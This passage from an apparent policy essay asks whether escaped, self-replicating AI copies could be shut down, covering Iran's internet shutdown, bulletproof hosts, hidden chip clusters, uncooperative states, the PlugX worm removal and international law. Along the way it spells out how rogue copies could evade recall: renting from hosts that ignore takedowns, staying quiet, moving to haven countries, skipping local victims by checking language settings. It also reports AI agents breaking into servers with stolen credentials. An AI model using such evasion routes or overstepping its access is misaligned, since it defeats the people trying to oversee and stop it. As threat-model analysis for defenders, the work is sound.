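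Some Iranian industry estimates are lower. The Iran Blockchain Association put losses at $16.6 million to $44.3 million a day, according to IntelliNews' *Iran's digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion in 70 days*. An official of another industry body told the state news agency that total losses were at least $10 million to $15 million a day, according to Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*. He put the 50-day total at close to $1 billion, although 50 days at $15 million a day comes to only $750 million.

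The shutdown cost Iran $37 million a day, nearly 4 percent of its daily output. In total it cost $3.3 billion, almost 1 percent of a year's output. Some people lost far more than others. Mansur said that online businesses had lost between 50 and 90 percent of their revenue, and that some had disappeared.

Iran could keep the shutdown going for so long partly because it left some services running. A slow national network still provided a few basic services, along with state-controlled news and messaging, according to SBS (2026). Leaving such a network on would weaken a shutdown aimed at AI copies. A copy in Tehran would have had great trouble reaching a server in Finland, but it might have reached other machines on the national network.

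Some traffic also got out of Iran. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity fell to roughly 20 percent of normal when the second shutdown began, then climbed past 75 percent by its end. The data do not show who was responsible, and most of the activity may have come from people with special access. But payments need very little network capacity, so a copy that paid for its own computing might keep paying during a similar shutdown.

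### Would an open society do the same?

Iran's leaders accepted these losses, so a high cost alone does not show that a government would refuse to act. They were also comparing the shutdown with the war, whose economic damage the Washington Examiner put at nearly $150 billion, about 45 times the cost of the second shutdown. Leaders who believed that rogue copies threatened a loss of that size might readily accept losing a few billion dollars.

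The shutdown also helped the leaders who ordered it. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) notes that the restrictions began months earlier as a response to protests, although the government called the shutdown a wartime necessity. The January blackout helped suppress news of the protests and of the crackdown that killed thousands. Shopkeepers and programmers bore much of the cost. An elected government trying to remove AI copies would get no such benefit from cutting off its citizens' internet access, and voters could punish it for their losses.

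Iran's government also had physical control of the connections it wanted to cut. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said in September that this might not last. If Starlink's satellite internet spread widely, he said, the state would have to cut the country's electricity in a crisis. His remark suggests that some officials would consider doing even greater damage, though Iran has not tested such a blackout.

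India provides some evidence that elected governments will accept large losses from shutdowns, at least when most of the country stays connected. Its authorities often shut down the internet, but almost always in particular regions or districts, according to Internet Society (2026). Top10VPN estimated that India's shutdowns cost $2.8 billion in 2020, more than any other country's that year. A local shutdown could help with a recall if responders knew which district the copies were in.

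A national shutdown in a richer country would cost much more. For the United States, with about 340 million people, Deloitte's rule gives around $800 million a day. This is almost certainly too low, since the failure of one Amazon region in 2025 cost US companies at least $500 million in less than 15 hours. Factnameh's formula gives $3.2 billion a day if the digital share of the economy is 4 percent, as in Iran, or $8 billion if it is 10 percent. At the highest of these rates, an 88-day shutdown would cost about $700 billion.

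Even that figure leaves out some of the worst harm. Vermeer notes that industrial control systems, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces all depend on the internet, and he expects that an unprepared shutdown would do massive economic damage. Exempting some of these services, as Iran did with its national network, would reduce the harm but leave connections that rogue copies could use.

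Iran's example is less helpful for judging a global cut, because no government controls the whole internet. A government can disconnect its own country without asking anyone abroad, which would give it some protection from copies elsewhere. If many governments did this, they would come close to a global shutdown without anyone taking control of all the Tier 1 providers. But copies inside each country could still spread over domestic networks, and copies in countries that stayed online could still reach one another.

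Iran also aimed its shutdown at ordinary people, most of whom had no other way to get online. Vermeer doubts that a shutdown would work against an AI that could find another way to connect. Leaders might accept as much damage as Iran did for a shutdown that worked, but still reject one that would probably leave the copies communicating.

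## Hosting companies that ignore takedown requests

The second premise of the argument for refusal is that some copies are beyond the acting authority's reach. A hosting company can keep them there even when no hostile country is involved. Suppose the official with four addresses writes to four hosting companies. Three reply within the hour, but the fourth never does, because its customers pay it to ignore takedown requests.

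*Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight US and foreign partner agencies, defines a bulletproof host as a provider that "knowingly and intentionally" markets and leases its infrastructure to cybercriminals. This intent distinguishes it from a careless host, which may leave complaints unread for weeks because it has too few staff but will usually unplug the server if the police call.

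A privacy-minded host may keep few customer records and contest a request in court, but authorities can still seize its machines. Dutch police seized a server belonging to Autistici/Inventati, an Italian provider that serves activists, at the request of US authorities, according to CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider's Server at US Request*.

The owners of hacked machines never agreed to host anything. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (Krebs, 2026) describes a network of at least two million compromised devices, including smart TVs and streaming boxes, that other people paid to send their traffic through. The FBI could hardly collect all the devices, so in July it seized hundreds of web domains tied to the network. The owners would probably be glad to have their devices cleaned if someone could tell them about the hack. A streaming box could relay messages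 between rogue copies, but it has far too little memory to run a capable one.

### What the customers pay for

Ransomware gangs, spammers and people who run fake bank websites all need servers that stay online despite complaints. The most detailed evidence on how hosts supply them comes from MaxiDed, a company registered in the Caribbean state of Dominica. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018, arrested two men and seized its servers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) analyzes more than seven years of MaxiDed's records.

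MaxiDed ran a marketplace and had no network of its own. Its 14 outside merchants offered servers that belonged to ordinary hosting companies, and ticked boxes to show which kinds of abuse they would tolerate. MaxiDed found the customers, handled their payments and kept 20 percent of each sale. Customers didn't know that a merchant was involved, and the 394 hosting companies generally had no sign of MaxiDed's involvement.

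The premium for a server that allowed abuse was smaller than researchers had expected. The median price of a dedicated server was $146 a month if it allowed abuse and $95 if it did not, a difference of 54 percent. For a virtual server, the prices were $35 and $25, a difference of 40 percent. Only servers for the riskiest uses cost much more, at about three and a half times the price of a server that allowed no abuse.

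Prices stayed low partly because supply far exceeded demand, with customers buying only a fifth of the abuse-tolerant packages offered. Customers also carried most of the risk, because they paid in advance and got no refund if a server disappeared. Those on the riskiest plans typically rented for one month, compared with three months for ordinary servers. MaxiDed made about $280,000 in seven years, before paying for staff or offices.

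Other hosts use shell companies to hide their connection to a customer's server. The US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) describes a host called Virtualine that sold this as an extra service. Virtualine promised that if the police made an official request about a customer, it would move that customer's server to a shell company with no apparent connection to Virtualine.

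These arrangements also have a weakness that would help with a recall, because the company that ignores the official's letter often doesn't own the machine. The official can write instead to the owner, which is usually an ordinary business with a reputation to protect. Because of abuse complaints, MaxiDed's suppliers shut down 2,656 of about 14,300 servers (19 percent) before the lease ran out. Noroozian and colleagues think "bulletproof" has become a misleading name for such hosts, since they mostly sell cheap, disposable servers.

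The other 81 percent ran at least until the lease ended. Many may never have drawn a complaint, because outsiders noticed little of the abuse. The most thorough of four blacklists with data for 2016 flagged only 85 of the 985 addresses that MaxiDed's customers were using. A rogue copy on such a server would survive mainly because the owner did not know about it, and the owner would find out once somebody supplied the address.

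### What enforcement has achieved

In one of the best-known actions against a bulletproof host, the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off in November 2008. McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the control servers of botnets that sent more than 75 percent of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). The companies acted after seeing evidence of this, and no raid took place.

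After the McColo shutdown, Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 percent. Other estimates ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus suspects that the lowest estimates came from organizations that counted only the spam that got past their first filters. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam fell in 87 percent of the regions that sent it.

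Spam began to rise again after two weeks and took four months to return to its old level. Disconnecting McColo had cut off the servers that controlled the botnets, but the hijacked computers that sent the spam were still infected and could still receive instructions. When McColo got back online for a few hours through another carrier, Telia, the same computers started sending spam again.

The MaxiDed takedown removed a catalog of 3,957 server packages, of which 2,921 openly allowed abuse. Noroozian and colleagues thought the takedown probably didn't disrupt the merchants, who lost at most the money MaxiDed owed them and could sell through other marketplaces. The researchers did not measure how many merchants did this, or how quickly.

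In 2025 governments relied more on sanctions, which forbid people and companies in the sanctioning country to do business with a host but don't by themselves take its servers offline. On February 11 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a host based in Russia. Within days, Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline, according to SecurityWeek's *127 Servers of Bulletproof Hosting Service Zservers Seized by Dutch Police*. They could do this because the machines were in their jurisdiction.

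The next target was Aeza Group, a St. Petersburg company that the United States sanctioned in July. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* lists ransomware gangs, sellers of password-stealing software and an illegal drug market among Aeza's customers. The sanctions also covered a British front company that leased internet addresses to criminals.

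By November, less than five months after Aeza was sanctioned, officials were accusing it of evading the sanctions. Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups* reports that they accused it of changing its brand and moving its infrastructure through another front company, Hypercore. The United States and Britain then sanctioned Hypercore too, according to The Record.

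On the same day, the two countries and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a Russian host accused of serving three ransomware gangs. In the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025), a senior British officer said such hosts offer a "safe haven" that "can appear resistant" to takedowns. The cases of Zservers and MaxiDed support his careful wording, because police got to the servers of both.

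Also in November 2025, Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers from a host that only criminals used, according to teiss' *Dutch police seize hundreds of servers in takedown of criminal hosting network*. The seizure stopped everything running on those machines, but the host had been in business since 2022 and had turned up in more than 80 investigations by then.

The guidance CISA and its partners published that month explains why network operators can't simply block these hosts. A host's servers often make up a small part of a network that legitimate customers also use, so blocking the whole network would cut them off too. A host can also obtain a new network number within two to five business days and move its addresses there. The agencies therefore recommend that operators share lists of specific bad addresses and keep them up to date, and they also recommend identity checks on people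 who rent servers. These recommendations are advisory, and nobody has reported what difference they have made.

The largest seizure of 2026 followed sanctions that had failed. The European Union sanctioned a host called Stark Industries in May 2025, describing it as a base for Russian cyberattacks. By September, two related hosting companies had taken control of its infrastructure, according to Krebs on Security. SecurityWeek reported that Dutch investigators arrested the two companies' owners on May 18, 2026, and seized more than 800 servers. One of the accused companies, MIRhosting, has since published its own review of its network data, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026).

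Even the loss of 800 servers may have made little difference. Aviatrix, a security company, summarizes a Dark Reading report as saying that hostile scanning and botnet-building from the network continued largely unaffected. The operators had kept their main block of internet addresses and could presumably use it with other machines. This account is secondhand and comes from a company that sells security products, so it is less well supported than the seizure itself.

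In July the European Union sanctioned two more Russian companies and their chief executive. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *New EU sanctions crucial step in international fight against cybercrime* (2026) said the sanctions were meant to make criminals' work harder and disrupt their business model, a more modest goal than closing the hosts.

The action against Virtualine in October achieved less than its publicity might suggest. The FBI seized the domain of Virtualine's website, so new customers could no longer find the company there. Since January, Virtualine had been receiving complaints, some from the authorities in three countries, about a forum that sold sexual images of children. It kept the forum online and helped the forum's operators build a second site. On the day of the seizure, the US Department of Justice said that Virtualine was still hosting the second site.

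The security firm Intel 471 reported in August that the crackdowns had driven customers to newer hosts run by former resellers, according to *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026). The market had split up, but demand remained.

Bulletproof hosts that lose their servers or names tend to recover within months, and can change networks within days. Air and colleagues' AI copies took 30 to 60 minutes to replicate. If enforcement against hosts that shelter AI copies moved at the pace of the Virtualine case, it would be far too slow to stop them from spreading.

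That comparison is partly unfair to the authorities, because seizing servers could do more lasting damage to a population of rogue copies than to a criminal market. A ransomware gang that loses a server rents another because its members are still free. When police seize a server that is running a rogue copy, the copy stops, and only copies running elsewhere can rent a replacement. The damage would last only if police reached most of the copies before the rest could replace them.

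### Whether these hosts could run an advanced AI

Thickstun told Ortutay that only massive data centers can run today's smartest models. If so, the number of hosts that ignore the police hardly matters, because none of them could run a model worth worrying about.

This objection does not apply to small models. At $1 to $2 an hour, the single chip that ran the model in the four-country test would cost $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. That is five to ten times the median price at MaxiDed for a dedicated server that allowed abuse. Adding MaxiDed's highest typical markup would bring the monthly cost to about $2,200 at most. A criminal business could afford that, as could a copy that earned money by fraud. The larger model from the same family would cost roughly $3,600 to $5,800 a month before any markup.

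It is harder to say whether these hosts could run a leading model, because developers keep the sizes of their models secret. Suppose a model has ten trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each with some loss of quality. The files would take up five terabytes. A common AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 63 chips would be just enough to hold the model. Eight machines with eight chips each would leave almost no room for the model's working memory, so a real installation would need somewhat more.

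At one to two dollars per chip per hour, those 64 chips would cost between $560,000 and $1.1 million a year. MaxiDed took in about $733,000 from all its customers in 2016, its best year, so a single copy of such a model could have paid it as much as all its other customers combined.

A model with one trillion weights would fit on a single eight-chip machine, which costs $5,800 to $11,500 a month. A wealthy criminal group could afford that too. Thickstun's argument therefore depends on the size of the model, which few people outside the leading companies know.

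A developer needs enormous data centers because millions of people use its model at the same time, but one copy working for itself needs only enough chips to hold the model and run it at a useful speed. Barnett's estimate that a cluster of a few chips can run a leading model applies to a single copy. The objection is much stronger against a large population of copies. A thousand copies of the ten-trillion-weight model would need at least 64,000 chips, and it is hard to imagine a chain of resellers and shell companies obtaining that many without anyone asking who wanted them.

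Large models would also spread more slowly. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the five-terabyte model would take about 11 hours to transfer, compared with seven minutes for the model in the four-country test. Responders would have about 11 hours to act between one copy and the next, or less with a faster connection.

We can't tell from MaxiDed's records whether bulletproof hosts offer AI chips today, because the records end in 2018, before there was much demand for servers that could run large language models. But a marketplace like MaxiDed can list almost anything that legitimate companies rent out, and some of those companies now rent out AI machines. How many it could list would depend on how carefully the companies check customers who want expensive hardware.

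A host might also refuse to serve a rogue AI. MaxiDed barred some content, including child abuse material, from at least some of its servers, and Virtualine claimed to bar both child abuse material and terrorism. Neither ban meant much, since MaxiDed's owners ran a file-sharing service that distributed images of child abuse, and Virtualine knowingly hosted a forum that sold them. Still, knowingly sheltering a dangerous AI would attract far more attention than sheltering spammers, and the host might fear the AI itself. But the host might never know, because a copy that paid on time would look like any other customer who wanted a fast machine and didn't want to answer questions.

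### Hidden clusters

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was much more pessimistic than Thickstun in its 2024 threat model for rogue replication. It considered copies running on many hidden clusters of chips and judged that it would be impractical for the authorities to find them.

Rogue AI copies could run on clusters that have no connection to bulletproof hosts. Large numbers of AI chips are already privately owned, and a copy with money could rent machines from companies that do little to vet their customers, or pay people to buy and install them. This may be safer for the copy than using a notorious host, whose addresses investigators already watch.

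Some of the uncertainty in 2024 was about whether models could do any of this, and the four-country test has since resolved part of it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 used stolen credentials, Ortutay reports. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, blamed lax security around the test environment and said such agents were doing what they had been trained to do. That is a reasonable objection to calling them rebellious, but it is less reassuring about hosting, because a copy that reaches someone else's hardware by following its training still has to be removed.

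Governments have also become more active since METR published its threat model, sanctioning several hosts and seizing well over a thousand servers. The identity checks that CISA and its partners recommend would make hidden clusters harder to rent if hosting companies adopted them. But most of these sanctions and seizures involved services that advertised to criminals or produced a stream of victims. Virtualine boasted on a public forum about how many complaints it had ignored. A rogue copy that kept quiet and paid its bills with honest work would give investigators far fewer leads than one that lived off fraud, which would leave victims, payments and complaints to trace.

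Thickstun and METR are therefore partly discussing different copies. Small models can run on small hidden clusters, and they are also the easiest for bulletproof hosts to run. Such hosts could probably keep copies of freely available models going for months by moving them between rented servers. They might keep a few copies of a leading model running at a high price, especially if leading models are smaller than Thickstun supposes. They could not run a large population of the biggest models without using the same chips, buildings and suppliers as legitimate companies.

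When a bulletproof host rents its machines from an ordinary company, the authorities can go to that company, which can switch off a copy without the host's consent once it knows which server the copy is on. If the host owns its chips, police can still enter the building. The copies that would remain are those on machines in a country whose government protects the host or declines to act against it.

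## States that will not shut the copies down

Only a country's own police can lawfully enter a data center there to seize a machine. If the government doesn't send them, the whole country can become a haven for rogue copies. A government might fail to act for four reasons, and each calls for a different response from officials who want the copies shut down.

A government may be unable to shut the copies down. Its police may have nobody who can find one customer's program in a large data center, or rebels may control the region where the data center is located.

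A state may also doubt a foreign official's claim that certain servers are running a rogue AI, because the claim looks much like an attempt to get a competitor's computers switched off. The official could share the evidence, but that might reveal how intelligence agencies watch foreign networks.

Some governments might gain from the copies. A country that cannot build a leading model could study an escaped one or put it to work. Copies that earned money locally or attacked only the country's enemies would be useful even if nobody there controlled them.

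A government may accept that the copies are dangerous and still refuse to remove them because it would lose too much. The United States hosts 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If an American official asks a small country to shut down one data center, that country may have to give up much of its computing, mostly to protect people elsewhere.

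Outsiders would struggle to tell these reasons apart, because a government that wants to study the copies can say that its police are still looking for them.

The uncooperative state could also be the developer's own. Suppose copies of an American model were running in American data centers and attacking banks in Europe. The US government would bear most of the burden of a shutdown. It might also want to protect the company, keep the incident secret or continue using the model in its armed forces. European officials would then have to request a shutdown and wait for a reply.

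### Asking another state to act

The usual procedure is *mutual legal assistance*, in which one state formally asks another to use its police or courts. A prosecutor drafts the request, which the justice ministry checks and sends to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check it against their own law, often asking whether the conduct is a crime in both countries. They then pass it to a local prosecutor or judge, who orders the police to act.

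The procedure can lead to a seizure, as when Dutch police took the Italian provider's server at the request of US authorities. But it exists mainly to collect evidence for trials, and it is slow. In 2014 the committee that oversees the main cybercrime treaty found that replies to requests for electronic evidence typically took six to 24 months.

That treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia, China and India are not among them. Each party must run a contact point that answers at any hour, and one party can quickly ask another to preserve data before somebody deletes it. An official could use the contact point to report a rogue copy within minutes. However, preserving data is nearly the opposite of recalling a copy, and the treaty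 gives the official no right to have the machine running it switched off.

A later protocol would speed up emergency requests and let authorities ask foreign companies directly for a customer's identity, which would help trace whoever rented a server. Fifty-two states, including the United States, had signed it by June, but only four (Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia) had ratified it, one short of the five it needs to take effect.

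The United Nations adopted a wider cybercrime convention in December 2024. Ninety-six countries have signed it (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). It needs 40 ratifications to take effect and has three. The Dutch government's treaty database lists these as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam (Verdragenbank, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and India have all signed, so the convention could one day connect states that the Budapest Convention does not.

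The United States has not signed the UN cybercrime convention. When other countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, the State Department said that it "continues to review the treaty", The Record reported. Russia, which first proposed the convention, plans to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

Even a treaty in force might not cover a rogue copy, and a government could use that as a reason to refuse to cooperate. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)* explains that the UN convention will require cooperation only on crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Breaking into a computer often qualifies, and police can investigate a break-in before they know who did it. But a copy that rented its server and paid the bill may not have committed any crime, and criminal law generally requires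 a human or corporate suspect.

### Deleting the copies without permission

An official who can't wait for another state to act might try to delete the copies remotely. But international law generally forbids a state from exercising its powers on another's territory without consent, a principle the Permanent Court of International Justice stated in 1927. Many lawyers think this also applies to police who send commands to a computer abroad.

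Governments disagree about whether entering a foreign computer violates sovereignty. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that it does not by itself break a specific rule on sovereignty. France said the next year that unauthorized entry into French systems could violate its sovereignty. The Budapest Convention lets investigators access stored data across a border only if the data are public or someone with lawful authority over them agrees, and it does not cover deleting programs.

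A state can excuse some breaches of international law as *countermeasures*, which are otherwise illegal acts that answer another state's illegal act. A rogue copy is not a state, so the state using this excuse would need to show that the host country had broken an obligation of its own. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. A government might have broken this rule if it knew about the copies and could have stopped them, but not if it lacked the means.

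A plea of *necessity* fits rogue copies better because it doesn't require the host country to have done anything wrong. A state can use it when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and when doing so wouldn't seriously harm another state's essential interests. Deleting one program might qualify, but disabling a data center that also runs systems for the host country's hospitals probably wouldn't.

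### The PlugX worm

The closest real case is a worm version of PlugX, spying software that Chinese hacking groups have long used. A group called Mustang Panda released this version around 2020, and it spread by itself, copying itself onto flash drives and from them onto other computers. The US Justice Department says the Chinese government paid the group to develop it.

Each computer infected with PlugX contacted a fixed numeric address and waited for commands. By September 2023, no server was responding at that address. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) describe how they took it over for $7 on behalf of the French security company Sekoia. Over the next six months, 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries contacted their server. That total probably counts many computers more than once, since home connections often change address. On any one day, 90,000 to 100,000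 addresses contacted the server.

The worm had a built-in command to delete itself, and its encryption was weak enough for the researchers to send that command. They could delete the worm from a computer with a single reply, which was the same for every computer. A more thorough method needed six replies and also cleaned any infected flash drive that was plugged in, but it removed and rearranged files on the drive.

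Sekoia could therefore have removed the worm from computers in most of the world without anyone's help. It held back because its researchers were worried about the legal consequences, according to The Record. Instead, they offered "sovereign disinfection". Paganini (2024) explains in *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* that each country's authorities could receive a list of infections on their own networks and decide whether to have them removed.

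Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the data and 22 expressed interest in removal, but only ten went through with it, fewer than 6 percent of the countries with infections. Sekoia built a website in one week where officials could choose which networks to clean, so technology did not hold them up. Paris prosecutors and French police supervised the work, which began on July 18, 2024, ten months after Sekoia took over the address. The campaign sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses.

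The FBI tested the delete command and then asked a court in Pennsylvania for permission to use it on computers in the United States. It obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on January 3, 2025. The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. Most owners did not know they had the worm, so the FBI arranged for their internet providers to tell them.

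The French-led and American totals may overlap, but even if they don't, they add up to fewer than 10,000, about a tenth of the addresses that contacted Sekoia's server on a typical day. SoS-VO's *Researchers Sinkhole PlugX Malware Server With 2.5 Million Unique IPs* lists Nigeria, India, China, Iran, Indonesia, Iraq, Britain and the United States among the most heavily infected countries. Removal could not have been complete, because the worm also survived on offline computers and unplugged flash drives.

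The PlugX case suggests that most governments will not act quickly on a foreign company's offer to clean their networks, even when the work is free and does little damage. But they had little reason to hurry, because the worm's original controllers had gone quiet and Sekoia held the address that could have been used to send it new orders. Governments would probably move faster against AI copies that were robbing their banks. Removing those copies would be harder, though, because a rogue copy is unlikely to obey a delete command from a stranger.

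### Russia and ransomware gangs

Many ransomware gangs have operated from Russia for years. Their software often checks a computer's language settings and shuts itself down if it finds Russian. Russian authorities have little reason to pursue the gangs as long as they leave Russians alone. Russia's constitution also forbids the government to extradite Russian citizens.

In 2021, after an attack stopped a major American fuel pipeline, President Joe Biden pressed Vladimir Putin to act. In January 2022 Russia's security service detained 14 suspected members of the REvil gang and said it was responding to a US request. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the cooperation collapsed. A Russian court later sentenced four of the men to four and a half to six years in prison.

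The arrests are strong evidence that Russia had the means to act. It could find gang members when its leaders wanted something from Washington, and it lost interest when relations broke down. A similar bargain might get rogue copies shut down, but only while the two governments were willing to make deals.

Rogue copies could win the same tolerance by behaving as the gangs do. A copy that attacked only foreign companies and spent its earnings on local servers would do its host country little visible harm. It could do this without any arrangement with the government. To avoid local victims, it could check a computer's language settings as the gangs' malware does, which takes only a few lines of code.

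### How many states would have to agree

PlugX infected computers in more than 170 countries, but about 15 of those countries had over 80 percent of the infections. AI hardware is far more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that, since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States, about 10 percent to China, and the remaining 18 percent or so to all other countries.

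The US government could also order American companies to switch off machines they own in other countries, although the governments of those countries might forbid the companies to comply. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI found.

Agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover about 82 percent of the hardware. If copies chose machines at random and both countries immediately removed the copies on their machines, about 18 of every 100 new copies would survive. Each survivor would then have to make five or six more copies to replace itself. A capable copy could improve its odds by looking for machines in havens, since a machine's country can usually be identified from its address.

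The amount of hardware in the havens would then limit the number of copies. Stanford HAI puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a common Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with ten trillion weights would need about 64 such chips, so a country with a thousandth of the world's total, or about 17,000, could in principle run more than 260 copies. This is a rough upper limit, because the unit measures speed rather than memory and the chips already have other users.

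A few hundred copies of a very capable model could still do a lot of harm, so a recall of large models would need more than two governments. Researchers at Oxford University counted about 32 countries with specialized AI data centers in 2025, which is a rough guide to how many governments would be needed. Small models can run almost anywhere, so their list of countries would look more like the one for PlugX.

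Governments also don't know where all the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. The owners have reason to hide these chips from American investigators, and perhaps from their own government.

Barnett and colleagues argue that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. They see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, but they judge that no working prototype exists for chips that securely report their own location. They want international tracking to start soon because delay will make it harder.

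### Whether a shared danger would unite rivals

One view is that governments would cooperate because a rogue AI threatens the country hosting it as well as everyone else. A copy that nobody controls might attack the local power grid. A government that sheltered a copy to study it would take the same risk as the developer that lost it, probably while knowing less about the model.

Recent diplomacy gives this view some support. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments described the plan in nearly the same words, except that the White House called AI "super intelligence". Players in the RAND exercise also wanted to work with China.

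Such a channel would let an American official warn Beijing about copies in a Chinese data center, but it would not oblige anyone to switch them off. The leaders reached no formal agreement on AI at their summit (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to hinder cooperation.

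The opposing view is that rivals would not trust each other enough to act on the danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects several relevant arguments, although these concern the race to build advanced AI rather than escaped copies. Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true, and notes that it can be hard to tell who carried out a cyberattack or an act of sabotage.

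A rogue copy would make that problem worse. If a copy running on servers in Russia attacked an American bank, US officials might suspect that Russian intelligence was controlling it and calling it rogue as an excuse. Russia would have trouble proving otherwise. Russian officials might suspect that the Americans had released the copy on purpose, or had made up the story to inspect Russian data centers.

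Verification would be just as awkward. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian uses are so closely mixed. Inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets to check that it was keeping an agreement. They would need similar access to confirm that a government had deleted its copies, and even then it could have kept the files on a disk elsewhere.

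Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. This would also help with a recall, because a government could open its civilian data centers to inspectors without exposing its armed forces. Copies could still survive on the military machines, which would remain closed to inspectors.

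Both views may be right at different stages of an incident. A country has little reason to let inspectors in if it hosts only a few copies and they harm only foreigners. If the copies were also damaging its own hospitals and power grids, its leaders would have their own reason to act, but by then there might be too many copies to remove.

### Forcing a state to act

Other governments could put pressure on a state that refuses to shut the copies down. Sanctions are the mildest option. A country can't evade them by changing its name and moving its equipment, as the sanctioned companies Aeza and Stark Industries could. But sanctions on a country usually take months or years to hurt, and its leaders may hold out. The United States and its allies could also stop supplying the country with AI chips, since one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the leading ones. That would limit how many copies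 the country could host in future, but it wouldn't remove any already there.

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a more forceful option in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to stop one another from building destabilizing AI by threatening sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Barnett and colleagues note that the plan also includes export controls and tight security to keep AI away from rogue actors.

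The plan targets governments that are building a dangerous AI and can decide to stop. The same kind of threat might persuade a government that is sheltering copies for its own benefit. It would achieve nothing against a government that can't find the copies, and it might confirm the suspicions of one that already thinks the accusation is a trick. An ultimatum would also alert the copies, and even a very large model could move to another country within half a day.

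Sabotage would not require the host government's consent. An attacker who knew which machines to target might disable them without disrupting other users. But the host country would see a foreign power breaking into its data centers during a crisis. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. An operation meant only to delete rogue copies could look like a step toward neutralizing that deterrent.

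Iran's attacks in the Gulf showed that a state can bomb a data center, but doing so also cuts off service to bystanders. International law allows a state to use force in self-defense against an armed attack, but governments disagree about whether this permits strikes on a country that is only unwilling or unable to stop an attacker on its soil.

Nuclear weapons limit foreign strikes on rogue copies more firmly than the law does. James Fearon argues in the same collection that even a state with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Bombing a building where copies run is less drastic than an invasion, but it carries some of the same danger. No state could count on using bombs to eliminate rogue copies in Russia or China, so strikes are a realistic threat mainly against weaker countries, which have less of the hardware the copies need.

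Threats could also make future copies harder to find. Mueller lists concealing and hardening AI facilities among the ways a state can protect itself from attack. Governments that expected strikes would have good reason to hide their data centers, and investigators would then know even less about where large models could run.

Mueller also considers rewards, such as sharing technology. These suit governments that lack the means to act or can't afford the losses. Foreign engineers could help find the copies, and richer countries could pay for the lost business or lend computing power while a data center was off. By the earlier estimate, even a three-day shutdown of Amazon's largest region would cost less than $20 billion. If a country feared the copies, paying that amount would be much safer than bombing the data center.

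## Getting many firms and governments to act at once

A government or hosting company that could remove the copies on its own machines might still wait to see whether others do the same. The third premise of the argument for refusal is that recall fails unless nearly everyone acts at nearly the same time. If so, each party has to guess what the rest will do before deciding whether to accept the losses from a shutdown.

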